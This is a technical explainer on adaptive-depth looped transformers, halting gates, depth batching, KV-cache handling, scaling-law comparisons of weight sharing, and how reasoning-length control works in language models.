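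During training, the software draws r at random, with an average of 32. Most draws are below the average and a few are far above it, so the block has to work at many depths. To limit memory use, the software calculates weight updates from only the last eight loops. At 32 loops, a token goes through 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers. The shared block holds about 1.5 billion parameters, and the opening and closing stages together hold about as many. By the 2N rule, a token then takes about 100 billion FLOPs, as many as in an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model.

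### From a penalty on steps to a distribution over them

Training with random loop counts prepares a model to stop at any depth, but doesn't give it a rule for when to stop. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a learned stopping rule that predates the transformer. The method lets a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time, take several internal steps on each element. After each step, a small unit outputs a halting value between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first step where these values add up to at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Its output is an average over all the steps taken, with each step weighted by its halting value, except the last, which is weighted by the remainder, R, so that the weights add up to exactly 1.

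Suppose the halting values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. They add up to 0.7 after two steps and 1.3 after three, so the network stops after the third. The weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

Prediction loss alone gives the network no reason to save steps, so Graves added a penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + τ × (N + R)

N is the number of steps taken and τ is the penalty per step. In the example, N + R is 3.3, so with τ = 0.01 the penalty adds 0.033 to the loss. Another step is worth taking only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than roughly τ. Training can't adjust N gradually because N is a whole number, but it can reduce R by raising the earlier halting values, until their sum reaches the limit one step sooner.

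The designer has to choose τ by hand, and the results depend heavily on it. Graves found large improvements on synthetic tasks such as parity and addition, but little improvement in predicting Wikipedia text, though the network took more steps at the spaces between words, where the next character is hard to predict.

The Universal Transformer (Dehghani and colleagues, 2018) brought this method to transformers. It applies one shared block to all positions in a text and calculates separate halting values for each position. When a position stops, the model copies its vector unchanged to later steps so other positions can still attend to it. On a set of simple reading-comprehension tasks, the model took more steps when an answer depended on more facts.

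PonderNet (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) replaced the weighted average with a probability distribution over stopping steps. Its halting value is the probability of stopping at a step, given that the network has not already stopped. The network makes a prediction at every step, and the training loss averages the losses of these predictions, weighted by the probability of stopping at each step. A second loss term replaces the penalty per step. It pulls the distribution towards a geometric one, in which each step is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. The designer therefore chooses a typical number of steps, which is easier to interpret than the penalty weight τ. At run time, PonderNet decides at random whether to stop after each step.

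### Huginn: stopping when the state settles

Huginn has no trained component for stopping. It stops when the distance between the states after two successive loops, relative to their size, falls below a threshold. This rule resembles the saturation measure in CALM but is better justified in Huginn, because the training encourages the state to settle. In line with this, Geiping and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after fewer loops on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, than on GSM8K mathematics problems.

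Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, measured how many loops this rule can save on GSM8K. With a fixed number of loops, Huginn solved 11% of problems at six loops, 25% at nine and 33% at sixteen. Further loops made no difference, although Huginn was trained with 32 on average. With the stopping rule, it performed well down to an average of about eight loops per token, and did better than with a fixed count at every average depth.

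Huginn wrote out its reasoning in these tests, but one hope for looped models is that they could reason internally instead. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested this on the same benchmark by telling Huginn to answer directly. Accuracy was much lower than when the model wrote out its steps, and adding loops did not make up the difference. The study also found little sign of step-by-step reasoning inside the loops, though it did not rule it out.

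### Ouro: an exit gate after every loop

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as were used for Huginn. Ouro 1.4B repeats all 24 of its layers up to four times, and Ouro 2.6B does the same with its 48 layers. Only the embedding and the output matrix are outside the loop.

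After loop t, an exit gate calculates a probability of stopping from the token's vector hₜ:

λₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and w and b are the gate's trained parameters. The survival Sₜ is the probability of not having stopped by the end of loop t:

Sₜ = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₜ), with S₀ = 1

The probability of stopping at exactly loop t is

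pₜ = λₜ × Sₜ₋₁

and the last loop gets all the probability that is left. The model doesn't draw at random from this distribution. It adds up the probabilities and stops at the first loop where the total reaches a threshold q. Suppose the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops:

| Loop | Exit probability λ | Probability of reaching this loop | Probability of stopping here | Cumulative total |
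|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 4 | none needed | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The token stops after loop 2 with q = 0.5, after loop 3 with q = 0.8, and after all four loops with q = 0.9. A user can change q without retraining the model.

Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. In the first, they trained it together with the model, using the loss

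p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + p₄ℓ₄ − β × H(p)

where ℓₜ is the prediction loss after loop t and H is the entropy of the stopping distribution. Without the entropy term, the gate tends to put all its probability on the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate moves probability towards them. They then count for more in the loss, improve further and attract still more probability. The entropy term counteracts this by rewarding a distribution that is spread out. It has the same effect as PonderNet's second term with a uniform distribution in place of the geometric one, so it favours no particular depth. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops and β = 0.1, but training was unstable, and they continued with four loops and β = 0.05.

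In the second stage they froze the model and trained only the gate, this time on whether looping had helped. For each token, they measured how much the latest loop had lowered the prediction loss (I, set to zero if the loss rose) and turned this into a target for the probability of continuing:

target = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

The target is almost exactly 1 if the loop lowered the loss by 0.2, and 0.68 if it lowered the loss by 0.02. Zhu and colleagues say a target near 0 means the gate should stop, but with these constants the target can't fall below 0.44, its value when I is zero. A gate that matched its targets exactly would never give an exit probability above 0.56, so users should choose q by testing it rather than treat it as the probability that a token is finished.

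The next table shows how accuracy varied with the number of loops when every token went through the same number. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. The "Thinking" version of Ouro writes out its reasoning.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B on MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking on AIME 2024 | 3.0% | 52.0% | 70.3% | 64.7% | 56.3% | 39.0% |

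Most of Ouro's gain from looping comes from the second loop. Accuracy falls when the model runs more than the four loops used in training, and it falls steeply on AIME.

Zhu and colleagues also compared stopping rules on MMLU. At an average of 2.5 loops, the gate scored about 64% after the first training stage and 66% after the second. Running two loops on a random half of the questions and three on the rest would score 63.6%, the average of the two fixed-depth scores. By that standard, the gate learned little in the first stage about which questions need more loops. A rule that needs no training, which stops when the vector changes by less than a set threshold between loops, scored within one to two points of the fully trained gate.

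### Whether gates track difficulty

In *AdaPonderLM*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) tested gates on a different kind of loop. Their model runs through all its layers, then averages the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities it has just predicted. It adds this average to the token's input and runs again, using up to about four times the computation of an ordinary pass in total. Each run has its own gate, a small two-layer network, and a token stops for good when its gate value falls below 0.0001. To encourage stopping, the training loss includes the average of the lowest 10% of gate values, which pushes those values towards zero. A single gate shared by all runs was unstable and tended to stop either almost no tokens or all of them after the first run.

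Song and colleagues put the saving at about 10% of inference computation on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their detailed results suggest a saving of 5% to 7.5%, with computation falling from 4 times that of the unlooped model to between 3.7 and 3.8 times. At 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, perplexity was the same as with fixed loops, but average benchmark accuracy fell by 0.6 and 0.8 points respectively. Both models had completed pretraining with fixed loops before the team added gates. When the team trained a 410-million-parameter model with gates from the start, perplexity rose from 9.72 to 9.87.

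The gates responded to difficulty, though not perfectly. Tokens that stopped after the second run had an average prediction loss of about 1.0, compared with 2.5 for those that stopped after the fourth. But tokens that stopped after the first run were harder than those that stopped after the second. At equal computation, the learned rule gave a lower loss than rules that stopped a preset share of tokens after each run.

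Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) asked in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* why learned gates don't perform better. In the first stage of Ouro's training, the gate's stopping distribution also sets each loop's weight in the loss. A gate can therefore perform poorly because it stops at the wrong loop, or because it has distorted training so that the early loops predict badly.

To separate the two, they trained small models on Mano, a modular arithmetic task. An expression such as "+ × 5 6 4" means 5 × 6 + 4, and the answer is the remainder after division by 23, here 11. The number of operations, up to ten, measures difficulty. The models repeated a block of four layers up to six times. Some learned a gate together with the task. The others had no gate and were trained with a fixed weight for each loop in the loss, either equal for all loops or geometric (0.30, 0.21, 0.15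 and so on, with the remainder on the last loop). These models stopped when the gap between the two highest scores in the provisional prediction passed a threshold. The table gives the average number of loops needed for a given accuracy.

| Weights or target distribution | Stopping rule | Loops for 95% | Loops for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Score gap, no gate | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Geometric | Linear gate | 2.80 | not reached |
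| Geometric | Two-layer gate | 3.58 | not reached |
| Equal | Score gap, no gate | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Equal | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| Equal | Two-layer gate | 4.30 | not reached |

The gates responded to difficulty, assigning more probability to later loops when an expression had more operations. The problem was the predictions available at each loop. Popescu and colleagues confirmed this by freezing trained models and fitting new gates to them. The new gates stopped early with almost no loss of accuracy on a model trained with fixed weights, but a new gate did no better than the original on a model trained jointly with a gate. Joint training had made the intermediate predictions worse, which no stopping rule could fix.

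They then tested the released Ouro models, whose training they could not change, on six benchmarks each. They compared the gate with the best simple rule, choosing both on separate validation questions. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Most differences in accuracy were below one point, and the best simple rule varied from one benchmark to the next. A simple rule can therefore often replace Ouro's gate, but the user would have to find out which rule suits the task.

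Stopping early also saved time when the model worked on one question at a time. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the gate reduced the average number of loops from 4 to 2.53 and made the model 1.58 times as fast, while accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.4%.

A model's loops may sometimes correspond to the steps of a procedure. Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee trained small looped transformers with adaptive halting on decimal addition. The models could add longer numbers than any in their training data, and their successive loops followed the steps of the calculation.

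### Tokens at different depths in one batch

A busy service processes many requests together, and standard serving software runs every token in a batch through the same layers. If one token needs two loops and another needs four, the first has to wait for the second. Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to improve Ouro with reinforcement learning, because the fast text-generation software they relied on could not handle a varying number of loops.

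Continuous depth batching forms a new batch after every loop instead of after every token. The idea comes from earlier work on looped models, and Schwethelm and colleagues built the first complete implementation. It repeats the following steps:

1. Run the shared block once on all the tokens in the batch, whichever loop each of them is on.
2. Remove the tokens that meet the exit rule.
3. Run the closing layers on these tokens to get the next token of each text, and run the opening layers on the new tokens.
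4. Put the new tokens in the free places and run the shared block again.

In one recorded run with Ouro, a batch of 64 tokens went through two loops, and then one token stopped. The next token took its place for the third pass, after which 29 more tokens stopped and were replaced. The fourth pass combined 29 tokens on their first loop, one on its second and 34 on their fourth. Tokens on different loops can share a pass because every loop uses the same weights. An ordinary early-exit model can't refill a batch this way because tokens at different depths need different layers.

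Refilling matters most when reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. In that case, a pass with 35 tokens takes nearly as long as one with 64, so removing tokens without replacing them saves computation but little time. With large batches or long contexts, the time per pass depends more on the number of tokens, and refilling helps less.

Schwethelm and colleagues also calculated the largest possible speed-up. Let F be the FLOPs for one loop, F₀ the FLOPs for the opening and closing stages together, r_max the maximum number of loops and d the average number. Then

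largest speed-up in decoding = (F₀ + r_max × F) / (F₀ + d × F)

For Ouro, F₀ is small compared with F, so an average of 2.5 loops out of four allows a speed-up of at most about 1.6×. Prefill still runs at full depth, which lowers the limit to 1.51× if prefill takes 10% of the total time and to 1.32× if it takes 36%, the highest share in the tests. In Huginn, half of the layers lie outside the loop, which limits the saving further.

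They compared throughput with that of standard batching at full depth, using a single data-centre chip and three kinds of request: short instructions, chat, and summaries of long scientific articles. At the exit thresholds they chose, Ouro produced 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second, which was 96% to 99% of the calculated limit. Huginn produced 1.30 to 1.37 times as many, or 83% to 96% of the limit. Huginn did better without refilling, because its opening and closing layers take too much computation to run for a few tokens at a time. When requests arrived at random moments, as they would from users, the method also let the system handle more requests per second before a queue built up.

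The scheduling sets a minimum number of loops, because the software needs time to assemble the next batch and the chip would sit idle if it had to wait for the latest exit decisions. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore trained a lookahead gate for Ouro that predicts each exit one loop in advance. On GSM8K it was as accurate as the original gate, and both kept accuracy high down to an average of about 2.5 loops. But with the lookahead gate no token can stop before its second loop, so Ouro's speed-up can't exceed 2 even if every token is easy. Huginn needs at least three loops, two to produce the states it compares and one for the delay. These limits matter little at present because Ouro's predictions after one loop are poor, but they would waste computation in a model that predicted well after one loop. A gate that predicted the number of loops before the first one started did not work well.

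### Gaps in the stored state

Stopping early leaves gaps in the KV cache of both looped and ordinary models. The gaps are easier to fill in a looped model because all loops use the same matrices, so the software can copy the keys and values from the last loop the token completed. AdaPonderLM does this during training as well, so the model learns to work with copied values.

A solution that uses less memory is to store only one set of keys and values per layer, which each loop overwrites. This removes the gaps and cuts Ouro's cache to a quarter of its size. Zhu and colleagues reported that when they kept only the last loop's keys and values for generated tokens, Ouro 1.4B solved 78.85% of GSM8K problems, compared with 78.92% with the full cache. The prompt still needed a separate set for every loop.

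Schwethelm and colleagues could not reproduce this when they shared one set for the prompt and the answer. Ouro's accuracy fell from 78.09% to 0.23%, while Huginn's rose from 30.93% to 32.52%. Zhu and colleagues shared the cache only during decoding, which may partly explain the difference, but they had reported a loss of only about ten points when they also shared it for the prompt.

Schwethelm and colleagues measured throughput with the shared cache, so their speed-ups of up to 1.53 times for Ouro apply to a cache layout in which the released model solves almost no problems. To get both the speed and the accuracy, a developer would have to train the model for a shared cache, which other researchers have found recovers most of the lost accuracy, or accept the extra memory and copying that separate caches require.

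The gaps do more damage in models that have no separate entry for each token. Mamba replaces attention with a running state, a fixed-size summary that every token updates in turn. A looped Mamba model keeps one such state for each layer and loop. If a token skips loops 3 and 4, it doesn't update the states for those loops, so all later tokens work from an incomplete summary. *CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) gave looped Mamba models an exit gate trained like Ouro's. When the models actually skipped the remaining loops, the perplexity of a 370-million-parameter model rose from about 12 to as much as 600.

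They fix this by continuing to train the model with the gaps in place. Some batches run normally. In the others, each token drops out of the deeper loops once the gate stops it, and its vector stays unchanged, so the model learns to predict from states with the same gaps it will meet in use. The gate continues to learn, but only from the normal batches. After this training, perplexity stayed within 3% to 4% of its full-computation value no matter how many loops the model skipped.

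CHASE did better than an unlooped model at 370 million parameters but worse at 140 million. At the larger size, it had a perplexity of 12.30 with an average of 2.04 loops, compared with 12.72 for the unlooped model and 12.06 for a model that always ran four loops. At the smaller size, CHASE had a perplexity of 16.45 with an average of 2.15 loops, compared with 15.80 for the unlooped model. Yu and colleagues also report that benchmark accuracy was maintained, but this is weak evidence because all their models scored close to the level of guessing on most of the tasks.

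The time saved in processing prompts depended on how many were processed together. With one prompt at a time, stopping early made the 140-million-parameter model slightly slower than running all four loops. With 64 prompts together, the larger model ran up to 1.83 times as fast. The saving was less than proportional to the loops skipped, because each loop takes as long as the prompt with the most tokens still active. In one test, an average of 2.76 loops out of four should have given a speed-up of 1.45, but the measured figure was 1.29.

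## Comparing repeated layers with extra parameters at equal cost

Repeating layers takes as much computation as running new ones. A designer could build an ordinary 60-layer model with 3 billion parameters instead of running the middle 20 layers of the 40-layer, 2-billion-parameter example model twice. In most experiments on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the ordinary model predicts text better. How much better depends heavily on the design of the loop, and the looped model can be the better choice when memory or training text is scarce.

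### Predicting loss from parameters and text

Researchers compare such designs with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, measured in nats, so an increase of 0.06 nats raises perplexity by about 6%. The usual form is the Chinchilla law, named after a model that DeepMind trained in 2022:

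L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, usually without the embedding, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other two terms are the loss from having too few parameters and too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, with 2 × N × D for the forward pass and 4 × N × D for the backward pass, which calculates the weight updates. On a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text, and each budget has a model size that gives the lowest loss.

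In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm and colleagues fitted this law to ordinary 20-layer models. For a model with 98 million parameters trained on 970 million tokens, their constants give a loss of 1.56 + 0.57 + 0.60 = 2.73 nats. A model of the same width that ran a smaller block of layers four times reached 2.79 nats with the same training compute.

### Twenty layers with and without repetition

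That comparison comes from a study published in April 2026, in which Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models that each run 20 layers per token (an iso-depth design). The looped models have two opening and two closing layers. Between them, a block of eight layers runs twice, a block of four runs four times, or a block of two runs eight times. At equal width, all the models need the same KV cache and nearly the same FLOPs per token, but the looped ones store fewer parameters. The researchers trained 29 models of each kind, using six compute budgets between 4.6 × 10¹⁷ and 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

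They then extended the scaling law to count the looped parameters more than once:

L = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N_rec is the number of parameters in the repeated block, N_once is the number outside it, and r is the number of loops. The recurrence-equivalence exponent φ measures how close running one block r times comes to running r different blocks. It is 1 if the two are equally good and 0 if repetition adds nothing. The best fit for φ was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Adding models with 18 and 24 layers to the fit gave 0.47.

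Four loops are worth 4^0.46 = 1.89 blocks, which matches Schwethelm and colleagues' summary of roughly half a block per loop. The summary doesn't fit two loops, which are worth 1.38 blocks, or eight, which are worth 2.60. The next table applies the formula to models that use as much computation per token as an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the measured difference in loss when each design is at its best size for the compute budget.

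| Loops | Layers in the block | Parameters stored | Equivalent ordinary model | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,000M | 1,000M | none |
| 2 | 8 | 610M | 760M | 0.03–0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 410M | 590M | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 310M | 480M | 0.09–0.12 |

In the row for four loops, the ordinary model has 20 layers of width d with 12d² parameters each, or 240d² in total. The looped model has 48d² in its opening and closing layers and 50d² in its repeated block, including 2d² for the matrix that feeds the opening layers' output into each loop. It therefore stores 98d², or 41% of the ordinary model's parameters. Its effective size is 48d² + 1.89 × 50d² = 142.6d², or 59%. For an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, that is 590 million. Schwethelm and colleagues give 580 million because they leave the small matrix out when calculating effective size. Either way, a looped model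 with 410 million parameters matches an ordinary model of just under 600 million trained on the same amount of text, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

The gap remained at about 20 times the largest of these budgets, where a four-loop model's loss was 0.061 nats higher than the ordinary model's.

### Why φ changes with the training method

Full training calculates gradients through every loop, while truncated backpropagation, as in Huginn, uses only the last few. Schwethelm and colleagues repeated the looped runs at the four lower budgets with gradients through only the last half of the loops. This saved about 30% of the training FLOPs per token, which they used to train on more text. The loss fell because of the extra text and because the best model size was now larger, so the model takes more compute to run. But φ dropped from 0.45, its value for full training at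 these budgets, to 0.38. They suggest that the early loops no longer receive an accurate training signal, so each loop contributes less.

Hyperconnections had the opposite effect, raising φ to 0.65. In the standard design, each loop passes one vector per token to the next. With hyperconnections it passes two, and each loop has its own small set of learned weights for combining them. Schwethelm and colleagues expected this to improve information flow between loops. The two-loop model matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets, but they did not give the ordinary models hyperconnections, which might have improved those too.

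*How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) also adds a small trained correction to the shared weights for each loop, so the loops differ slightly. The corrections helped little with two loops but clearly helped with four or eight, and they added only 1% to 4% more parameters. An ordinary model with twice as many layers still had a lower loss for similar training computation.

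Truncating gradients to the last few loops is worthwhile when the number of loops is fixed, but a designer who can choose the number should use fewer loops and compute gradients through all of them. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, varied the number of loops and the number with gradients separately in nearly 600 runs. If a model must have eight loops, the best choice under their fitted law is to compute gradients through only the last two, which saves 34% of the training computation at equal loss. But four loops with full gradients use the same amount of training computation as eight loops with gradients through two, and gave a lower loss at all five model sizes tested.

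### How much two loops really lose

Xiong and colleagues also found a much smaller penalty for looping twice. Their law replaces r^φ, which grows without limit, with a factor that levels off at about 3. For full training it is

exp(1.11 × (1 − r^(−1.26)))

which gives 1.91 for two loops, 2.50 for four and 2.80 for eight. Consider again the 40-layer model that runs its middle 20 layers twice. With φ = 0.46, its effective size is 1 + 1.38 = 2.4 billion parameters. With the new factor it is 2.9 billion, close to the 3 billion of the ordinary 60-layer model.

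Xiong and colleagues' direct comparison supports the higher figure. At three budgets, they trained a two-loop model and an ordinary model, each at its best size. The looped model's loss was within 0.008 nats of the ordinary model's, with 27% to 32% fewer parameters. Schwethelm and colleagues had measured a gap of 0.029 nats at almost the same budget as the largest of these. Both teams used the same training recipe, so a likely reason for the difference is the layout, as Schwethelm's two-loop models repeat eight of their 12 stored layers and Xiong's repeat about half.

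Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, isolated the effect of sharing weights by training pairs of models that ran the same number of layers. One model in each pair used a single block twice, and the other used two separate blocks. The model with shared weights needed 8% more computation to reach the same loss at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 6% more at 10²⁰.

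They describe the best loss for a training budget C as

L = E + A × (C/C₀)^(−γ)

where C₀ is a fixed reference budget. A design that lowers A saves the same fraction of computation at every budget, while one that raises the scaling exponent γ saves a growing fraction. Weight sharing affected only A. Two other changes improved γ, and neither requires looping.

A boundary operator rescales the vector between blocks and adds the opening layers' output back in. Looped models normally have a similar operator, but many ordinary models don't. A standard transformer needed 1.12 times as much computation to match one with the operator at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and 1.25 times as much at 10²⁰. To match the two-loop model, it needed about 1.10 and 1.26 times as much, calculated from the paper's other ratios, so the two-loop model's advantage came almost entirely from the operator. Researchers who give the operator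 only to the looped model could mistake this gain for an effect of looping.

The other change is model growth. Chen and colleagues began training with two passes through the middle block and switched to four passes 50% to 80% of the way through the run. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, a standard transformer needed 1.36 times as much computation as a grown model with shared weights. It needed 1.55 times as much as a grown model in which the added passes had their own weights, copied from the trained blocks. If training computation is the only limit, adding new layers late in training is therefore better than looping.

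### When the number of parameters is fixed

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, held model size fixed and compared using extra training computation for more loops with using it for more text. They trained models with 140 and 370 million parameters at several budgets. For the smaller model, the best average number of loops rose from two at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to ten at 6.4 × 10¹⁹. At that largest budget, the looped model scored 16.2 on a collection of language benchmarks, compared with 15.0 for a model without loops trained on more text. At the two lowest budgets, the model without loops scored higher.

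These results are compatible with φ = 0.46. Any φ above zero means that looping raises the effective size of a model whose stored size is fixed. The only other way to improve such a model is to train it on more text, which helps less as the text term in the scaling law approaches zero. Schwethelm's looped models do worse than the models they are compared with because those models can use the same computation for new parameters.

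Repeating layers can save parameters without saving computation. Prairie's 770-million-parameter model, which runs the middle third of its layers eight times, scored 25.1 on the same benchmarks, almost as high as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters, at 25.5. But because of the repeated layers, by a rough count it uses twice as many FLOPs per token as the larger model.

As with Ouro, running more loops at test time can't make up for training with too few, because the gains levelled off near the average number used in training. A model trained with more loops also needs more of them at test time to reach its full quality.

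Scarce training text is another reason to loop. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens. As the compute budget grew, the best number of loops rose from about one to about seven. Looped models matched the best loss of larger unlooped models with 2.2 times less computation, even after the team had tuned the unlooped models to limit overfitting. Giving each loop its own weights did not bring the same benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest that overfitting depends on the number of stored parameters, which looping does not increase.

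### Replacing the lost parameters with experts

A mixture-of-experts model can add experts to get back the parameters that looping removes, without using more computation per token. *SMELT* (2026) describes a model in which the middle six of 12 layers run twice. To offset the computation added by the extra passes, the designers reduced the model's width from 1,280 to 1,056. This made each expert smaller, so they raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288, with each token still using eight. After they also adjusted the attention heads, the looped model had nearly the same FLOPs per token, total parameters and KV cache as the ordinary one.

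Under these conditions, looped models outperformed ordinary ones at every size tested, up to 54 billion parameters. The fitted scaling laws imply that looping saves 7% to 10% of training computation at a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs and 15% to 18% at 10²¹, although the 95% intervals for the larger budget run from 8% to 28%. Greater depth alone does not explain the gain, since an ordinary model with 18 layers had a higher loss than one with 12 layers and the same amount of computation. Two loops worked better than three or four, because each additional loop required a narrower model.

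### Recall and reasoning

Looping may help reasoning more than memorization. A model needs parameters to store facts, whereas reasoning may depend more on the number of steps it can run. According to Chen and colleagues, Saunshi and colleagues found that looped models performed about as well as ordinary models of equal depth on reasoning, but much worse on memorization.

Schwethelm and colleagues found a similar pattern in their largest pair of models, measured by the loss on correct answers. The four-loop model's loss was higher by 0.081 nats on factual recall, 0.050 on reading comprehension and 0.028 on mathematical word problems, but lower by 0.005 on simple reasoning puzzles. These figures come from one training run per model. When the team trained smaller models three times each, the differences in mathematics and reasoning were no larger than the variation between runs. The evidence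 for an advantage in reasoning is therefore weak, but the disadvantage in recall is well supported. SMELT's results also fit the idea that recall depends on stored parameters, because its largest looped model scored higher on world knowledge as well when total parameters were equal.

### Memory and the cost of running the model

Using fewer parameters does not always save much memory, because the KV cache can take up far more space than the weights. Schwethelm and colleagues calculated the requirements of models of width 2,176 on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, when each request has a context of about 4,000 tokens.

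| Model | Weights | FLOPs per token | Cache per request | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 layers | 2.55 GB | 3.1 billion | 0.71 GB | 105 |
| Eight loops, equal depth | 0.98 GB | 3.3 billion | 0.71 GB | 108 |
| Eight loops, equal parameters | 2.57 GB | 20.0 billion | 4.71 GB | 16 |

On a phone that serves one user with short texts, the weights take up most of the memory, so the useful comparison is between models with equal parameter counts, provided the phone can handle the extra computation. A busy service should instead compare models with equal FLOPs per token and equal cache. There, the equal-depth model's smaller weights make room for only three more requests, a small benefit given its higher loss. If training compute is the limit, the comparison should fix total training FLOPs and use the best size for each design.

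Loops also add latency because each one must wait for the one before. Parallel Loop Transformers avoid this by giving each later loop the previous token's result from the loop before it, together with the current token's embedding. The previous token's results are already available, so all the loops for the current token can run at once. In tests by Ekbote and colleagues, the original version lost much of the benefit of looping. Rescaling the two inputs separately before combining them restored that benefit, and the parallel version could then outperform ordinary looping of the whole model.

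## Letting the model decide how long to reason in text

A looped model gains depth by repeating some of its layers before it writes a token. A model that reasons in text instead runs the whole network again for each token and carries its intermediate results forward as words. This works with an ordinary transformer, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models that do it. These companies now mostly let the model decide how many reasoning tokens to use, and users can raise or lower the amount.

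### Why writing adds depth

In one forward pass, the 40-layer example model applies 40 layers in sequence, each working on the result of the one before. A calculation that needs a longer sequence can't be done in one pass. Writing "408" avoids this limit because the next pass starts at layer 1 with that result in its input and only has to subtract 39. With n reasoning tokens, the sequence can be up to 40 × (n + 1) layers long.

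The KV cache doesn't provide this extra depth by itself. Layer 10 can read the keys and values that layer 10 computed for earlier tokens, but nothing that layers 11 to 40 computed. A result from the last layer can reach the first one only through the written token, which holds at most 17 bits of information if the vocabulary has 128,000 entries.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes which problems the extra depth lets a transformer solve in theory. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer that answers at once can't solve some simple sequential problems, such as simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine. It can if the number of reasoning tokens grows in proportion to input length. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve every problem that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. These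 proofs show that suitable weights exist but don't establish that training will find them.

Reasoning in text delays the answer because the model has to write the tokens one after another. At the 1.3 milliseconds per token calculated earlier for the 2-billion-parameter model, 5,000 reasoning tokens add 6.5 seconds.

### From worked examples to reinforcement learning

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight worked solutions into the prompt of PaLM 540B. The model imitated them, and its score on GSM8K rose from 18% to 57%. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" often had a similar effect. Reasoning stayed fairly short until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length. According to OpenAI's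 *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems in AIME 2024 with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for what it produced. The main loop is:

1. Choose a question with an answer that a program can check, such as a number or a piece of code with tests.
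2. Let the model write a group of complete responses, each with its own reasoning.
3. Give a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation.
5. Make every token of the responses with positive results more likely, and every token of the others less likely.

If one response out of four is right, it gets a value of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Any behavior that leads to more right answers, such as checking a result or trying a second approach, becomes more common without anyone having to show the model how to reason. DeepSeek's first model of this kind went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024 during training, while its average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

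Some of that growth was an artefact of the training formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that DeepSeek's formula divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong response of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets, so the model learns to make its wrong responses longer. Removing the division reduced token use without hurting accuracy.

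### Limits, settings, routers and self-regulation

Only a hard token limit guarantees a maximum cost. The software stops the model when it reaches the limit, which may be in the middle of a calculation. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead insert the marker that closes the reasoning at the limit, so the model has to answer with the reasoning it has done so far. Their software can also prolong the reasoning by replacing that marker with the word "Wait", which raised their model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%.

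An effort setting gives the model a target without enforcing it. Developers can train a model to follow one, as Aggarwal and Welleck did in *L1* (2025). They wrote a desired length into each prompt and used the reward

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |desired length − actual length|

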